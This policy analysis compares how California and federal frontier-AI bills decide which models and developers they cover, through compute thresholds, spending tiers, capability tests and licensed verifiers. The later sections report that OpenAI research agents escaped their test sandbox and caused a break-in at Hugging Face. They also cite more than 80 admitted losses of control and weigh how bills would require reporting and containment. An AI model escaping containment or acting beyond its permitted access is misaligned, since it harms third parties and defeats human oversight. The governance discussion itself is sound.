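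Applying rules to large AI companies rather than individual models would avoid wrongly excluding those companies' small but capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly too small to be covered by SB 1047. They also describe a developer with two models: a highly capable agent that lacks information about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable alone, but the agent could use the other model's information. Some dangers, such as a spy stealing a valuable training method, don't come from any particular model that a rule could cover.

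A law of this kind also doesn't have to define a "new model" or a "frontier model". It could require covered developers to disclose at regular intervals whether they had found dangerous abilities or tendencies in anything they were training, storing or deploying. OpenAI could not have avoided such a duty by calling GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model".

A spending trigger attached to SB 53's existing reporting duty would have made no difference in the case of the Hugging Face break-in, because SB 53 already covered OpenAI and the break-in fell outside the law's definition of an incident. Regular disclosure would probably have revealed the break-in, since such disclosure doesn't depend on anyone being hurt.

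One objection is that a developer could split its research among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking, bankruptcy and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. So few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to spot.

They find a different objection more worrying, that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less. Suppose a company with 30 employees takes an openly released model with 32 billion parameters, which took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens of worked solutions from a frontier model, which takes

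6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^10 ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP.

Suppose a company spends $20 million in a year and releases a model that turns out to be good at breaking into hospital networks. The law does not cover the company because its spending is below the $1 billion trigger. If OpenAI had released the same model, the law would have applied. Lowering the trigger to $10 million would cover the company, but also many start-ups that pose no such risk.

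If the worked solutions came from a covered developer's model, a regulator could still require that developer to watch for customers who collect its model's answers in bulk. This would not help if the solutions came from an openly released model that anyone can run.

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the most advanced developers would still need special oversight even if dangerous models were common. That is true, but it doesn't help with the 30-person company, and they admit they have no "very good answer" for risky systems behind the frontier. If there were only a few such companies, a second law could cover them. Otherwise, Ball and Ramakrishnan favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they warn that strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty. Their proposal therefore works better as an addition to rules about models than as a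 replacement.

### Compute first, capability tests second

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, both recommend using compute as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would have light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, and would take on more expensive duties only if the tests found dangerous abilities.

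In the earlier example, three of the five imaginary models (P, S and T) are dangerous. The example shows what the second stage adds, assuming the tests are perfect.

| Compute filter | Models tested | Models with full duties | Wrong exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | P, Q, R, S, T | P, S, T | none |
| 10^25 FLOP | R, S, T | S, T | P |
| 10^26 FLOP | T | T | P, S |

The tests remove every wrong inclusion, but the wrong exclusions are the same as with compute alone, because nobody tests models below the compute threshold. The safety benefit comes from being able to lower that threshold. A regulator that could never impose full duties on all five developers might reasonably ask all five for a test.

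A low filter could also cover the 30-person company's model, but only if compute from the original training counts toward the threshold. The company's fine-tuning used too little compute to meet the threshold of any filter in the table. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16,000 times what the company used.

Real tests are imperfect, so the second stage can also cause wrong exclusions. If tests miss one dangerous model in five, adding them to a compute threshold that covers 30 dangerous models will release six of those models from the full duties. Treating inconclusive results as positive, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, would reduce this number but increase wrong inclusions.

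Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise the concern that if a law applies only when a developer finds dangerous abilities, the developer has a reason not to look for them. Such abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Lawmakers can address the incentive not to look by requiring tests for models above the filter and having outsiders run or check them. They can address the risk during training by basing some duties, such as protecting the weights, on compute alone, so that these duties apply before anyone has a test result.

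### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer could no longer tell in advance whether the law would cover its model.

Suppose the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, and that run used 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^26. A developer starts work on a model that will use 2 × 10^26 FLOP and be ready in a year. If the largest run grows fourfold in that time, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26 and the model is out of scope. If the leading company delays its next run, the threshold stays at 10^26 and the model is in scope. The developer's duties therefore depend on a rival's secret plans. A regulator would have to collect compute figures from every leading developer and publish the resulting threshold.

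A threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger would have to fall over time. At the estimated rate of improvement in algorithms, it would halve every nine months, dropping from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and a half. A developer that had planned a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model to stay out of scope could come under the rules before finishing it. Coming into scope unexpectedly is worse for a developer than unexpectedly dropping out, because it may already have spent the money on the model and may lack the staff to comply.

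Lawmakers have mostly protected certainty by making thresholds hard to change.

| Rule | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by delegated act | Up or down |
| California's SB 53 | The Legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | Up or down |
| A 2025 federal bill | Congress, by joint resolution, on a proposal from the Secretary of Energy | Up or down |
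| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | A Commerce Department official, by regulation | Up only |

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the 2025 federal bill, which, like SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, which is quicker than amending the statute. The Legislature removed that power to meet opponents' concerns and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

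The last row comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version of a bill that its sponsors have since revised. An official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. These changes could never give a developer new duties, which is very good for certainty. But the bill also tells the official to set the thresholds to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. If better algorithms made models below the thresholds dangerous, the official would have to ask Congress to act.

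Advance notice could protect developers without a ban on lowering the threshold. The same 180-day delay would work for a lower threshold, especially if models whose training had already begun got extra time. The delay would leave some dangerous models uncovered for a few months, but the ban leaves them uncovered until Congress passes another law.

### Checks by someone other than the developer

OpenAI alone decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need certain safeguards and that the models in the Hugging Face break-in were below Critical. The July FRONTIER Act would give independent verification organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, more influence over such decisions. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan explains that each of the largest developers would have to retain one of these organisations, which could see unredacted records at any time. An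 organisation that concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A separate yearly audit would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. A developer could not avoid the verifier's judgment by reading its framework narrowly. However, the standard is loose, because a very useful model could pass even if it were quite dangerous.

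A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short. It would have a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored, which gives verifiers a reason to report their doubts. But the developer would still choose and retain its verifier, which discourages such reports, so the bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report to Congress on whether the verification industry remains independent.

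Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* also recommends independent assurance, but notes that a private market for it "does not yet exist". A law can create demand for auditors much faster than anyone can train them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. California avoided the problem by leaving audits out of SB 53. The earlier version of the bill would have required them from 2030, giving the market several years to develop.

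Even a good verifier would review only the companies required to retain one. The July bill bases that requirement on revenue and spending, so a developer that put itself in too low a tier would have no verifier to object. Basing tiers on money does have a practical advantage, because an accountant can check those figures more easily than anyone can check a claim about a model's abilities. At NASA, officials outside a project check its software class before approving changes to its requirements. An AI law could copy this by requiring a developer to file a short, signed explanation whenever it decided that a model or incident fell outside the rules.

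### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The July FRONTIER Act takes much of its language from SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model. It defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained such a model or started to. Two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counted together with affiliates. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

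Spending is a better sign than revenue of what a developer can build, and California's test was weak because it relied on revenue. But the bill covers only developers that meet both a spending and a revenue threshold, so a developer with low revenue can fall outside it despite very high spending. In the following cases, the first two companies have each trained a frontier model, and all three spread their spending evenly over the three years.

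| Developer | Revenue, three years | AI spending, three years | Ball and Ramakrishnan's test | FRONTIER Act tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded start-up | $20 million | $4.5 billion | Covered | Lowest |
| Established developer | $4 billion | $15 billion | Covered | Large |
| Company with a distilled model | $5 million | $50 million | Not covered | None |

The start-up would have to report incidents and publish information when it released a model. It would not need a safety framework or a yearly audit, although it spends $1.5 billion a year. The established developer would need both, but not a licensed verifier. Removing the revenue condition would correct these two cases and leave the third unchanged.

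An earlier draft from some of the same sponsors, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had a wider gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it required more than $50 million in revenue even for the lowest tier, so the start-up would have had no duties. The draft was broader in one respect, because its definition of catastrophic risk did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. The FRONTIER Act restored that condition.

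### Whether the federal proposals reach unreleased models

By early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer; and the MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on incident reporting and audits.

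The proposals differ in when their main checks apply, which matters a great deal for models like the research model that led the Hugging Face break-in.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Licensed private organisations | Private organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Main check | Continuing review of the largest developers (July text) | Government approval before release | Tests before internal or external deployment |
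| Would the check have reached the research model? | Very likely | No, unless OpenAI sought to release it | Yes, if OpenAI's use of it counted as internal deployment |

The July FRONTIER Act would most clearly have required a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control of such model", without the death or injury that SB 53 requires. It also drops the injury condition for stolen weights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post by a writer who is not a lawyer, interprets the loss-of-control clause as covering any model that breaks out of its test sandbox, which seems right. The bill does not define loss of control, so developers and officials would have to work out whether a brief, harmless escape counts. If it does, OpenAI might have had to report each of the more than 80 losses of control that California says the company admitted to.

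Sponsors of the bill had this kind of case in mind. In a July statement published by Rep. Trahan's office, Rep. Erin Houchin called a model's recent escape from its test environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

Other provisions of the July text also cover unreleased models. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. However, the bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a developer might argue that a model still under test is neither. That argument is weak, because the power to suspend development would make little sense if the bill covered only products on sale.

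In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for new language on containing models. Such language would address preventing escapes rather than reporting them.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies when a developer wants to release a model. OpenAI had not released its research model, so it would not yet have needed approval. A licensing system can be strict about products and still leave a company free to run a dangerous model internally. To cover the break-in, the system would need separate duties for testing and internal use.

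The SAFE AI Act draft covers internal deployment directly, but its required government tests could still come too late. OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them, and a developer could argue that such testing happens before deployment, even internal deployment. If so, the government tests might come after the most dangerous period, or a model might escape during them. To prevent this, the draft would need to count any run that gives a model tools and a network connection as internal deployment, or set separate containment rules for tests.

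Other parts of the draft depend less on deployment. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists incident reporting as a requirement. Introducing the outline, Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Hashim and colleagues add that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or require a set level of human oversight. Those limits could apply during development, before a company decides whether to release a model.

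Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. But the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

### How the government selects models for testing now

Federal agencies already examine some models before release. A June 2026 executive order by President Trump set up voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call.

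The government has not published how it chooses the models. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials use a compute threshold, capability tests or their own judgement, or whether a developer can contest the choice.

The reviews may be less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

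Unlike a fixed threshold, choosing models case by case lets officials ask for a capable model however little compute it used. The EU's power of designation is similar, but the EU has published criteria and must keep a public list. Without criteria or a list, developers cannot plan for a review, and nobody outside the government can tell when it has overlooked a dangerous model. Because the reviews come before release, officials also have no obvious occasion to examine a model that its developer intends to keep for internal use.
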